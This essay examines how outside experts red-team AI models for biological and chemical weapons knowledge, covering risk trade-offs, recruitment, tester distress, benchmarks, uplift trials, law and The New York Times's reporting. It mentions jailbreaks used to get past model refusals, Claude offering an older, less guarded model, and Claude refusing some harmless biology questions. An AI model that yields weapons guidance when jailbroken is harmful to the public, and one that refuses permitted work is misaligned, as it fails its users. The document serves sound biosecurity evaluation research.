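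The government built the centre anyway and had Battelle, which had also built the Clear Vision bomb, run it. By 2007, the Department of Homeland Security was checking each of the centre's projects against the convention before work started, but some officials on its review group also oversaw the research. Critics wanted another agency or the White House to take part in the reviews. Much of the work could be secret, so outsiders had no good way to tell whether Petro and Carus had been right about its benefits.

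Enemark accepts that there may be a strong ethical case for experiments against a specific threat, but he finds it hard to justify creating a threat that exists only in "a loyal scientist's imagination". By this standard, testing an AI model is mostly acceptable, because the model already exists and the tester doesn't have to guess what an enemy might build. She comes closer to the work Enemark criticises when she asks the model to invent a weapon nobody has thought of. She can still go wrong by assuming that an attacker thinks as she does, since an expert asks questions that would never occur to a beginner.

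Biodefence scientists were studying weapons that other people might make, whereas an AI company is studying its own product. The company can keep that product off the market, an option the government did not have with other people's weapons. But the testers are also helping to manage a danger that their client chose to create.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose misuse would be equally bad whether it resulted from the released model or from the test itself. Testing then reduces the expected harm if:

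chance of a fix × chance of misuse without the fix > chance that the test causes misuse

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will misuse the model if nobody fixes it, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that the test will lead to misuse, perhaps because someone steals the log. If the test has a 50 per cent chance of producing a fix, it prevents 5 in 100,000 of the risk and adds 1 in 100,000, so it lowers the overall risk. With a 5 per cent chance of a fix, it prevents only 0.5 in 100,000 and raises the overall risk. The break-even point is a 10 per cent chance of a fix.

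For a test to lead to a fix, the tester has to find the problem, the developer has to act on it, and the change has to work. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of a fix is about 51 per cent, and it falls to about 5 per cent if each step has a 37 per cent chance. So a virologist who is confident in her own skill can still be wrong to take the job if the developer is unlikely to act.

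More testers don't necessarily help. If ten people each add a 1 in 100,000 risk, together they add about 1 in 10,000, as much as the model originally posed. Even if their work guaranteed a fix, it would then remove only as much risk as it added. The later testers need to find something the earlier ones missed, or work in a way that creates much less risk.

Nobody knows the real probabilities in the formula, and a tenfold error in either of the small ones could reverse the answer. The losses may also differ, since a stolen log might reach one criminal while a released model reaches millions of users. A test that finds nothing can be useful if the model is safe, but if the tester missed something, the result may lead the developer to drop a safeguard.

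Timing also matters, because a leak can do harm even when it reveals only what others would eventually have discovered. Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5 per cent of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years and that would become widely known in ten years anyway. Revealing it today would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, increasing that part of the risk by half. Total risk would then rise by 2.5 per cent, for example from 10 per cent to 10.25 per cent, not by 2.5 percentage points as they write.

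Some people would also reject the calculation itself. Urbina and Ekins felt they had crossed a moral boundary just by generating their list of poisons, although they harmed nobody. A chemist who shares that feeling may think it wrong to draw out a weapon design even when the expected benefits outweigh the risks. The calculation also leaves out who bears the risk. The tester earns a fee and the developer hopes to profit from the model, but the people a leak might kill never agreed to the test.

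## Who agrees to do this work, and who stays away?

Nobody appears to have published a survey comparing the experts who agreed to test a model for an AI company with those who declined. The evidence consists of testimony, published names of testers, and the terms that recruiters offer. It covers people who said yes better than those who said no, because an expert who ignores an email from an AI company leaves no public trace.

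Of the 14 GPT-4 testers whom Murgia identifies, White is the only chemist, and none is a virologist. These names are hard to interpret because some of the biological-risk experts whom OpenAI approached may have declined, and others may have done the work but not wanted to discuss it with a newspaper.

### Reasons to accept

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, said in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) that companies can't fix a danger unless an expert warns them about it. This reason is close to the security researcher's duty to disclose.

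A tester may also influence the model's safeguards. After David Relman tested a chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025, the company added some protections, though he thought they were insufficient.

Early access probably attracts some people. White was interested in AI and drug design and got to use GPT-4 months before the public did, though he hasn't said this was why he agreed.

Most of this work is paid. OpenAI (2023) told applicants to its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside testers, that even five hours a year would be useful, and promised to pay members for each project. SecureBio paid biologists for every question they wrote about practical laboratory problems. It offered to name them in the resulting paper or keep them anonymous, and considered making the most active contributors co-authors. Doctoral students could take part after a year of graduate laboratory research,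 and for some, authorship may have mattered more than the fee.

SecureBio also paid a $200 referral bonus for each specialist a contributor recommended, if the newcomer wrote at least five questions good enough to keep. This is a sensible way to find rare experts, but people tend to recommend colleagues who think like them.

### Reasons to decline

Refusals are harder to document, so much of the evidence comes from the concerns that recruiters try to address. SecureBio's answers for prospective contributors address whether the project could cause harm. SecureBio feared that its questions could teach a model the knowledge they were meant to test, so it kept them away from developers and told contributors not to use a language model to write them. These precautions might not satisfy a biologist who shares Bakerlee and Alexanian's objection to brainstorming harm, because they don't change what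 she has to think about.

Employers' restrictions on outside work could exclude some experts regardless of what they think about testing. SecureBio acknowledged that contributors might face such restrictions and suggested that they look for exemptions for small jobs. It was willing to discuss other forms of acknowledgement for those who could not take money.

Confidentiality may put off academics, whose careers depend on publishing. OpenAI told applicants that projects often involve non-disclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely, although members of the network could still publish their own research. Relman's agreement prevented him from telling The New York Times which chatbot he had tested.

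Others worry about their reputations. A scientist in the American Midwest asked Google's Deep Research tool for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic, and spoke to The New York Times anonymously because he feared professional reprisal. The newspaper didn't say who he thought might retaliate. He was using a public product and may not have been working for a developer. He also did the test despite his fear, so his case is better evidence that scientists hide this work than that they refuse it.

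80,000 Hours offered anonymity to more than a dozen biosecurity experts so they would speak candidly, and noted that disagreements in the field can become contentious. One expert called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a biological threat, and another complained that technologists had a long history of exaggerating how easy it is to misuse biology. Experts who think this way have little reason to test AI models. These interviews date from about 2023, when models were much weaker, so some of the experts may have changed their minds.

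### The quarrel over gain-of-function research

Virologists may also distrust the people who recruit them. Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates*, explain that "gain of function" first referred to the two bird flu projects of 2011 and later to certain coronavirus experiments. Scientists never agreed on a definition. The argument became much more bitter during the pandemic because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory.

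*Virology in Peril and the Greater Risk To Science*, an editorial by four scientists, appeared in December 2022. The next month, 156 virologists published *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023), which said that "a small but vocal group" had confused reasonable questions about laboratory safety with uncertainty about where the pandemic began. The virologists feared that hearings in Congress could feed "an anti-science, fear-based movement". They credited gain-of-function methods with cancer treatments and a COVID-19 vaccine, and argued that several layers of review already covered the rare experiments that could make a virus more likely to cause a pandemic.

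Bahry (2023), a biologist at Carleton University in Canada, replied in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* that the origin of the virus was still unknown and that scientists had damaged public trust by playing down a laboratory origin too early. Bahry also thought that the riskiest experiments had brought fewer benefits than the virologists implied.

The two sides don't divide neatly by profession. Wain-Hobson, one of the harshest critics of the bird flu experiments, is a virologist. Warmbrod and her co-authors worked at a centre for health security, but they shared the virologists' complaint that the term was too vague. Goodrum and colleagues accepted that some experiments have risks that outweigh their benefits.

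Many virologists came to feel that outsiders were attacking their field, and biosecurity organisations such as SecureBio recruit some of the testers. A virologist who signed the 2023 article might suspect that her test results would be used to argue for restricting her own research. She might also dislike what the findings could mean for ordinary users, since Esvelt, for example, wants AI companies to withhold more biological information and share it only with approved people. Or she might volunteer because she thinks the testers need a sceptic. No one seems to have asked virologists how the dispute affects their willingness to test models, so its effect on recruitment is an inference.

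### Why security finds volunteers more easily

A security researcher can build a career on attacking systems by collecting bounties, getting public credit for the flaws she finds and giving talks about them. Interviewers for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of people who attack language models, found their 28 participants by approaching the most active people in online discussions and asking each one for more names. This worked because the participants had been sharing their work openly on Slack, Discord and Twitter. Virologists who get weapons protocols out of AI models have no equivalent place to share their work.

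Developers can therefore recruit attackers with a public announcement. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a new safeguard, most of whom had applied through its website. Applicants described their experience of *jailbreaking*, or getting around a model's safeguards, and answered open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus graded their effort, skill and ethics from 1 to 5, and Anthropic admitted those with the highest scores.

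Large open calls can also work outside security. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to their uplift study through professors, mailing lists and social media. Over 2,000 registered, and the study had 527 usable entries. But these recruits were non-specialists, who had less professional reputation to lose. Specialists are much scarcer. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours thought only a small group worldwide had spent more than a few hundred hours on problems where AI and biology meet.

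Biologists may now be getting a similar career path. OpenAI has advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* with deep knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and "an adversarial mindset". Biologists uncomfortable with thinking like an attacker would probably not apply.

### The psychological burden

Research on testers' distress is limited, and most of it covers hateful, sexual or violent material. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical work on red teamers' well-being.

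Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who worked with harmful content in the summer of 2023 and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming, and most of them also moderated content or labelled data. Participants described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness to danger, and *moral injury*, the guilt or shame from acting against one's own values. The researchers found that people who were better at making a model produce harmful text could feel worse about themselves.

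The survey's averages were less alarming. People rated their sleep between fair and good and seldom had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. The red teamers worked with harmful content for a median of 15 hours a week, while most survey participants did so for 30 to 40. The researchers recruited people still in the job, so they probably missed some who had left because of distress.

One interviewee was relieved to use a prepared list of prompts because someone else had written them. Prepared prompts might help virologists too. A developer could have one person write the questions and another put them to the model, although the second person could then improvise less.

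For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots to insult people with their educational background, and measured their distress before and after. Distress and negative emotions rose sharply, and participants thought less of their own group, but their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants. Even so, 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and participants said the work gave them a sense of agency.

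That experiment had no comparison group. The researchers also excluded applicants with certain symptoms of trauma, so the effects could be larger in an unscreened group. The insults were about the participants themselves, which is rather different from reading a virus protocol.

The best argument that testing weapons knowledge could cause similar distress comes from Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. They collected no new data, but reasoned that red teamers help create harmful material, whereas content moderators mostly look at it. They cited an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the character wasn't real, and showed weaker signs when it communicated only by text. Pendse and colleagues also noted that red teamers in an earlier Anthropic study felt positive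 about their tasks, so distress is not inevitable.

Relman's experience fits their argument. The New York Times reported that he took a walk to clear his head after the chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resistant to treatment and release it. He was chilled by the model's cunning in answering questions he hadn't thought to ask. This is one person's account, and these studies can't show how common such a reaction is among virologists or chemists, or whether expecting it makes them decline the work.

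### Are cautious experts missing, and does it matter?

Cautious experts have several reasons to refuse to test models, and recruiters look for people who like adversarial work. Those who are afraid of creating hazardous text will probably stay away, but fear that terrorists will use AI may make an expert eager to take part. Relman and Esvelt, for example, both worry a great deal about misuse, and both have worked for AI companies. The pool of testers may therefore include many people who fear what the models could be used for, but few who fear the testing itself.

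Even if that is true, the findings may not be biased, because the missing experts might have given the same grades as those who took part. Their absence also matters less for an exam with a fixed answer key than for a small panel of graders like Mythos Preview's.

If there is a bias among testers, it could make models look either safer or more dangerous than they are. The people who know a dangerous pathogen best may be the most reluctant to discuss it, and a panel without them could miss an answer that would help someone build a weapon. Testers who want more work from a developer might also grade leniently. On the other hand, people who already believe in the threat are more likely to volunteer than those who find chatbots uninteresting, which could make models look more dangerous.

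A forecasting study gives some indirect evidence. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Only 6.6 per cent of those with internet access alone finished all three, compared with 5.2 per cent of those who also had mid-2025 AI models, a difference that could easily be chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked three groups to predict these results:

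| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster (30 people with a record of accurate predictions) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median predictions of 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate what beginners could do without a model. A tester who makes this mistake might exaggerate the danger by assuming that a beginner could follow a vague answer, or understate uplift by assuming that the beginner would have managed anyway. But these virologists were forecasting a trial rather than grading a model's answers, and there were so few of them that the differences between groups are uncertain.

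Developers could find out whether cautious experts are missing by recording everyone they invite and sending the same short, anonymous survey to those who accept and those who decline. The survey would cover their speciality, their employer's rules, how dangerous they think AI models are, and how they feel about handling hazardous information.

Researchers could test whether the absence of people who decline this work biases the results by having them and current panelists grade the same answers to harmless proxy tasks, which many decliners might be willing to read. If the decliners consistently gave higher uplift grades, current panels would probably be understating the danger, while lower grades would suggest that the panels overstate it. To learn which group was closer to the truth, researchers would have to give the same answers to novices in a laboratory and see how many completed the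 tasks.

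## What do testers attempt, and what do they leave alone?

Experts who agree to test a model still have to decide how far to go, but other people have usually made part of that decision already. Before a virologist starts testing, someone may have written the questions, chosen the materials and drafted her instructions. These choices can make a test safer, but they can also hide something the model can do.

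### Rules for writing questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions that measures how much a model knows about biological, chemical and computer attacks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. One version has 4,157 questions: 2,225 on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality.

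A public test that asked directly how to make a weapon could help someone make one, so the question writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. For example, published research on making pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to developing a new virus. In cybersecurity, they asked separately about the parts of an attack program, such as the part that does the damage and the part that sets it off. In chemistry, a single topic can include both harmless and very sensitive questions, so they collected questions near that boundary. The biology questions cover past weapons programmes and attacks, but the writers left out anything further about how to release a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

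The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the worries were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined every question in those fields, but not the cybersecurity questions. The lack of an extra check for cybersecurity fits the norms of security researchers, who often publish attack techniques, though it may also reflect a difference in how much harm a published question could do. Outside lawyers helped the team check the questions against US export controls, which restrict sending some technical information abroad.

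Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biology questions, about one for every dozen they published, and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers altered the models to remove hazardous knowledge. Leaving out the most sensitive questions apparently did little damage to the test. But both models were small by today's standards, and multiple-choice questions can't test whether a model could combine separate facts into a plan. The researchers accept that a high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous.

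The Virology Capabilities Test is the troubleshooting exam on which Claude models overtook the experts. SecureBio developed it with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from people involved in the test, reports that 57 virologists helped produce its 322 questions. Many questions came from obscure practical problems in the virologists' own experiments, and the developers wanted the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. The experts who provided the human scores did not answer questions they had written or reviewed.

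The test excludes "explicitly hazardous material", according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 279-question version. Virologists can still write a useful exam under this rule because much of their practical skill applies to any virus. Someone who can work out why cells keep dying in a dish could use that skill to make a vaccine or a weapon. Even with this material excluded, OpenAI's o3 scored in the 95th percentile among the experts.

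Another SecureBio exam, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, also covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, but for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because someone might use them as weapons. It is difficult even for specialists, whose median score is below 31 per cent.

### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous work

A written exam can't show whether a beginner could do the work at a laboratory bench. No responsible researcher would test that by asking beginners to make a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help. The Active Site trial, whose results the virologists predicted so poorly, used harmless proxy tasks instead (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

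The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous answers.

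The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Together they resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene for a glowing green protein. Researchers use adeno-associated viruses in gene therapy, partly because they are not known to cause disease. Participants received no instruction apart from safety training and a general lesson on using AI models. They had a goal and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest.

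Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed this sequence. In the model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, though that difference could be chance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 stages, and a larger share of the model group got through each stage but one.

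Because so few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that access to a model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 novices in 100 would succeed with the internet alone, the central estimate is that about 28 would succeed with a model. The interval runs from 15, which would mean that models hinder novices slightly, to 52.

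This proxy can show whether models help beginners with practical skills that harmful work also requires. It revealed problems that an exam would have missed. Models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people in the model group lost some confidence in the models, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped them.

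The proxy can't show whether these novices could have carried out an attack. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a terrorist would have to find one and buy materials without attracting attention. The organisers also separated the tasks and simplified some of them, so nobody took a project from start to finish. A dangerous virus might be harder to make than the harmless one, and it could infect the person making it. Models may also have less information about dangerous viruses, particularly if a developer has removed material about them from the training data. For these reasons the trial could overstate the danger, but it could also understate the danger from later models or more skilful users, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

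Even for this harmless version, an ethics board approved the protocol, and an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results before authorising publication. Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board. The board was not wholly independent, because one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers founded. The funders had no authority over the trial's design.

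A cheaper kind of proxy test uses no laboratory. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues used software to grade instructions that models wrote for common laboratory procedures. This method is safe and easy to repeat, but it can't show whether a beginner could follow the instructions.

### Two studies from 2024

Testers can limit the danger by using proxy tasks. Two studies from early 2024 instead asked people to research biological attacks, and they used different safeguards. The models they tested are long out of date, but organisers of uplift studies still face the same choices.

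In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) divided researchers into 15 small teams that played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult. Each team wrote a complete plan for a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and 11 also had one of two AI models.

For OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course each completed five research tasks. Half of each group could use GPT-4. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote one task for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task involved a different agent and process, so the five answers combined would not give a participant a plan for any particular weapon.

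| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What people wrote | One full attack plan per team | Answers to five unrelated tasks |
| Time allowed | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | One supervised session of up to five hours |
| Who could take part | Researchers, with no security clearance required | US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check |
| Security | Protected network and a custom chat interface | Encrypted access to the model; experts worked under observation without phones |

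OpenAI also required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and take training in confidentiality and dual-use research. It kept the number of participants low because every repetition of the study would expose more people to hazardous information. RAND barred its teams from using the dark web or printed material, but it did so to keep the teams comparable.

Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from the models. Among RAND's 12 main teams, those with a model scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale than those without one. In OpenAI's study, average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for experts with access to GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with access.

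OpenAI's safeguards made its test less sensitive. With only 100 participants, the test could detect only very large effects. For security reasons, GPT-4 ran without web browsing or data analysis, tools that might have made it more useful. Splitting the work into unrelated tasks kept participants from learning too much, but it also prevented the test from measuring whether GPT-4 would help someone combine the parts into a whole plan. The time limit probably mattered less, since 98 of the 100 participants finished.

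The experts used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals, so the model's safeguards may partly explain their smaller gain.

One internet-only team in RAND's study may have been reluctant to do the task. It spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and it scored lowest of the four teams without a model. Mouton and colleagues suspected that the objection and the low score were connected, but they did not call the objection a moral one, and the team may simply have found the scenario implausible. Both of the main teams that had a model for the same scenario scored higher, so if the internet-only team was holding back, its reluctance made the models look more useful than they were.

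### What the law forbids

American criminal law deals mainly with weapons and intentions. Section 175 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or to help a foreign state or an organisation do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison. Even if prosecutors can't prove a plan to use an agent as a weapon, someone can receive up to ten years for knowingly possessing a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Section 229 applies the treaty ban on chemical weapons to individuals and forbids helping anyone else break it.

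As under the treaties, a text log is not a weapon. But both sections also cover attempts and conspiracies, so a tester who collected answers for someone planning an attack could commit a crime without doing any lab work.

Section 842(p) of the same code forbids people to teach or demonstrate how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it, if they intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence. It also forbids them to give the information to someone they know plans to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A virologist who reports a model's answer to its developer so that it can block such answers has neither the intent nor the knowledge that the offence requires.

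British law on terrorist information is stricter. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. It is also an offence to possess a document containing such information or, since 2019, to view one online. A log with workable instructions for a weapon could easily count as a document of this kind. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person sympathised with terrorists or meant to help them, and the maximum sentence is 15 years.

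The law allows a defence of reasonable excuse, and once a defendant offers evidence of one, prosecutors have to disprove it. The Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent to the case. In 2019 Parliament added academic research and journalism as examples of reasonable excuses. Paid testing for an AI company is not among the examples, but the list is open-ended, and a court would probably accept a properly supervised test. A virologist who keeps a copy of the log at home after her contract ends would have a much weaker excuse.

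Both countries therefore clearly forbid making or keeping a biological agent as a weapon, and knowingly instructing someone who plans to use one. The law is less clear on other questions. Section 229 forbids "developing" chemical weapons but doesn't specify when a design on a screen, such as Urbina and Ekins's list of molecules, would count. Export rules could apply if an American tester emails a model's answer to a colleague abroad. They generally exempt published information, but a model's new combination of published facts is harder to classify. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research doesn't resolve these questions, because it controls federal funding and creates no crimes.

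A written agreement with the developer can help a tester prove her purpose, but it can't authorise her to break the law.

### Stopping before assembly

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer, probes models for dangerous biological advice even though he has long warned about information hazards. In a 2023 classroom exercise, he and his colleagues asked students with no scientific training to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested several possible pathogens and given general advice on obtaining them, but the students made nothing. Esvelt also helped write the WMDP benchmark, and Li and colleagues cite one of his essays to explain why they did not build a public collection of sensitive questions.

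He is willing to ask alarming questions but wants to limit who sees the answers. A virologist who follows Bakerlee and Alexanian's advice against brainstorming might not ask the questions at all. Both positions reflect a concern about dangerous information, but they differ on whether a developer can do enough with an answer to justify getting it from the model.

The best-known demonstration of this kind took place at the White House in the spring of 2023. Officials saw a small box of test tubes containing ingredients that a chatbot had helped to identify. The ingredients could have been assembled into a dangerous pathogen, but nobody had done so. According to Bloomberg's 2024 account, Rocco Casagrande carried the box and briefed the officials. Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, founded Gryphon Scientific and later co-wrote OpenAI's study.

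Other accounts connect the materials with Esvelt. Both versions could be true if Esvelt helped prepare the demonstration and Casagrande presented it, but that division of work is a guess. There is better evidence for Casagrande's role than for Esvelt's.

The unassembled tubes could show officials that someone had used a chatbot's advice to gather ingredients, but not that the ingredients would have worked or that a beginner could have combined them. Anyone who imitates the demonstration also takes on risks that a tester at a keyboard avoids. American rules on the most dangerous pathogens cover some genetic material as well as whole viruses, so a person can break the law without assembling a virus.

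### What instructions change

A developer's instructions can widen or narrow what testers attempt. Michael Feffer and his colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, published in November 2026. Human testers were frequently given a list of things they must not do, while AI agents were often told that ethical limits did not apply.

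The researchers then ran a simulation based on five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each, and the researchers tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the 20,812 attacks that remained after technical failures.

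Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples, and 14.4 per cent when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined harm, at 15.1 per cent compared with 18.7 per cent without a definition. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition draws a boundary and may trigger a refusal. But the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways, so they may not have caused the differences in success rates.

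More precise instructions did not reliably produce more harmful answers. For physical harm, the success rate was 14.6 per cent when the instructions named only the general category and 12.5 per cent when they named a particular poison. On one heavily guarded model, the rates were 13.9 and 5.3 per cent. A developer that tells testers to ask only about the most notorious weapons could miss harmful answers that broader questions would bring out.

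The attackers in this study were all models, so it doesn't measure experts' restraint. A chemist might read a definition of harm as permission to ask about everything it covers, or as a warning to avoid those topics. Her reaction to an example could also depend on whether she thinks it is safe to copy. To learn how instructions affect experts, researchers would have to give different instructions to similar groups, perhaps with a harmless proxy task, and compare what they asked.

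### When restraint makes a model look weaker

A tester can stop without weakening the test once a model has given answers that would oblige the developer to add safeguards. Asking for the missing details would create more hazardous text and probably wouldn't change the decision. The White House officials took the briefing seriously without seeing a finished pathogen.

If a tester stops before reaching the limit of what a model can do, and nobody else continues, the test understates the model's capability. The risk is greatest in open-ended probing, because one person chooses both the questions and the follow-ups. If a virologist asks only for a general approach, nobody can tell from her log whether the model would have supplied the details. Sometimes a model volunteers more than the tester asked for, as a chatbot did with David Relman, but developers can't count on that. In an exam with fixed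 questions, the only omissions that matter are those made by the people who wrote the questions.

In an uplift study, the effect depends on who holds back. Suppose specialists would normally give plans written with the internet 4 points out of 9 and plans written with a model 7 points, an uplift of 3. The numbers are invented, but they show how restraint can change the result:

| How the writers behave | Internet only | With a model | Measured uplift |
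|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Everyone omits a detail worth 1 point | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Everyone stops once the plan is worth 5 points | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Only the internet group holds back, losing 1 point | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The third case is the worrying one because only writers with a good model reach the point where they feel uncomfortable. Organisers would see a small uplift and might conclude that the model helped little.

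The same problem could affect Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, which depends on experts giving a model the top grade for rare insights. An expert who thinks it wrong to brainstorm new weapons may never ask the questions that would elicit such insights, and so would have no reason to give that grade. There is no evidence that this happened with Mythos Preview.

Developers can reduce the problem without pressing experts to go further than they think is right. They can ask each tester to name the subjects she avoided, and then treat those subjects as untested. They can also have their own staff or an automated system ask the model the remaining questions, and have the expert only grade the answers, if she is willing to read them.

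## What do testers report, and what do they withhold?

Outsiders learn what testers found mainly from system cards, and occasionally from testers who talk to journalists.

### The New York Times investigation

In April 2026, The New York Times reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations it had received from experts who test models for AI companies. Some of the chatbots were publicly available. They had explained how to buy genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it in public, and some had suggested ways to avoid detection.

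David Relman told the newspaper about his test of an unreleased model, which upset him so much that he went for a walk. He asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen or print certain other details because he feared inspiring an attack. His confidentiality agreement with the developer kept him from naming the chatbot, so readers can't compare his account with the company's system card or ask the company why it didn't add the stronger protections he thought were needed.

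Kevin Esvelt could name the chatbots he had probed. He shared conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude on subjects that included airborne dispersal, threats to livestock and a new toxin. He withheld others he considered too dangerous to share. The anonymous scientist in the Midwest got an 8,000-word virus protocol from Google's Deep Research. He said it wasn't entirely accurate but could still have helped someone who meant harm.

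The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the ideas for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked at one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, but he too worried about experienced people using AI. The article doesn't give every expert's verdict, so readers can't tell how far the seven agreed.

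Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google said Gemini's answers came from an earlier model and that its own biologists had judged them to be public information and harmless. It added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. OpenAI said much the same about ChatGPT's answer on airborne dispersal. Esvelt thought a biologist could fairly easily adapt Claude's toxin, which was meant for rodents, to work on people. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed, citing an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what an attacker would need. She also said Anthropic had made Claude cautious enough to refuse some harmless biology questions.

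Nobody can settle these disagreements without reading the conversations. The people and organizations involved also have interests. The companies were defending their products, Esvelt has warned about the dangers of synthetic biology for years, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. The article is good evidence that chatbots sometimes give alarming answers, but it can't show how often, because the scientists chose which conversations to share.

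Reporters themselves used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss a lethal virus. Claude refused to answer their questions about a crop disease but offered to switch to an older version, which answered in detail. Sanderford said the offer was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

### Caution, contracts and security clearances

Relman withheld some details out of caution and others because of a contract. Testers with security clearances may also have a legal duty of secrecy. Each of these restrictions covers different information, and a different person can lift it.

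| Reason for silence | What the tester withholds | Who can allow disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Professional caution | Pathogens, methods, and corrections to a model's mistakes | The tester |
| Confidentiality agreement | Whatever the contract covers, which may include the model's name and all results | The developer |
| Security clearance | Classified facts, and whether an answer matches them | An authorised government official |

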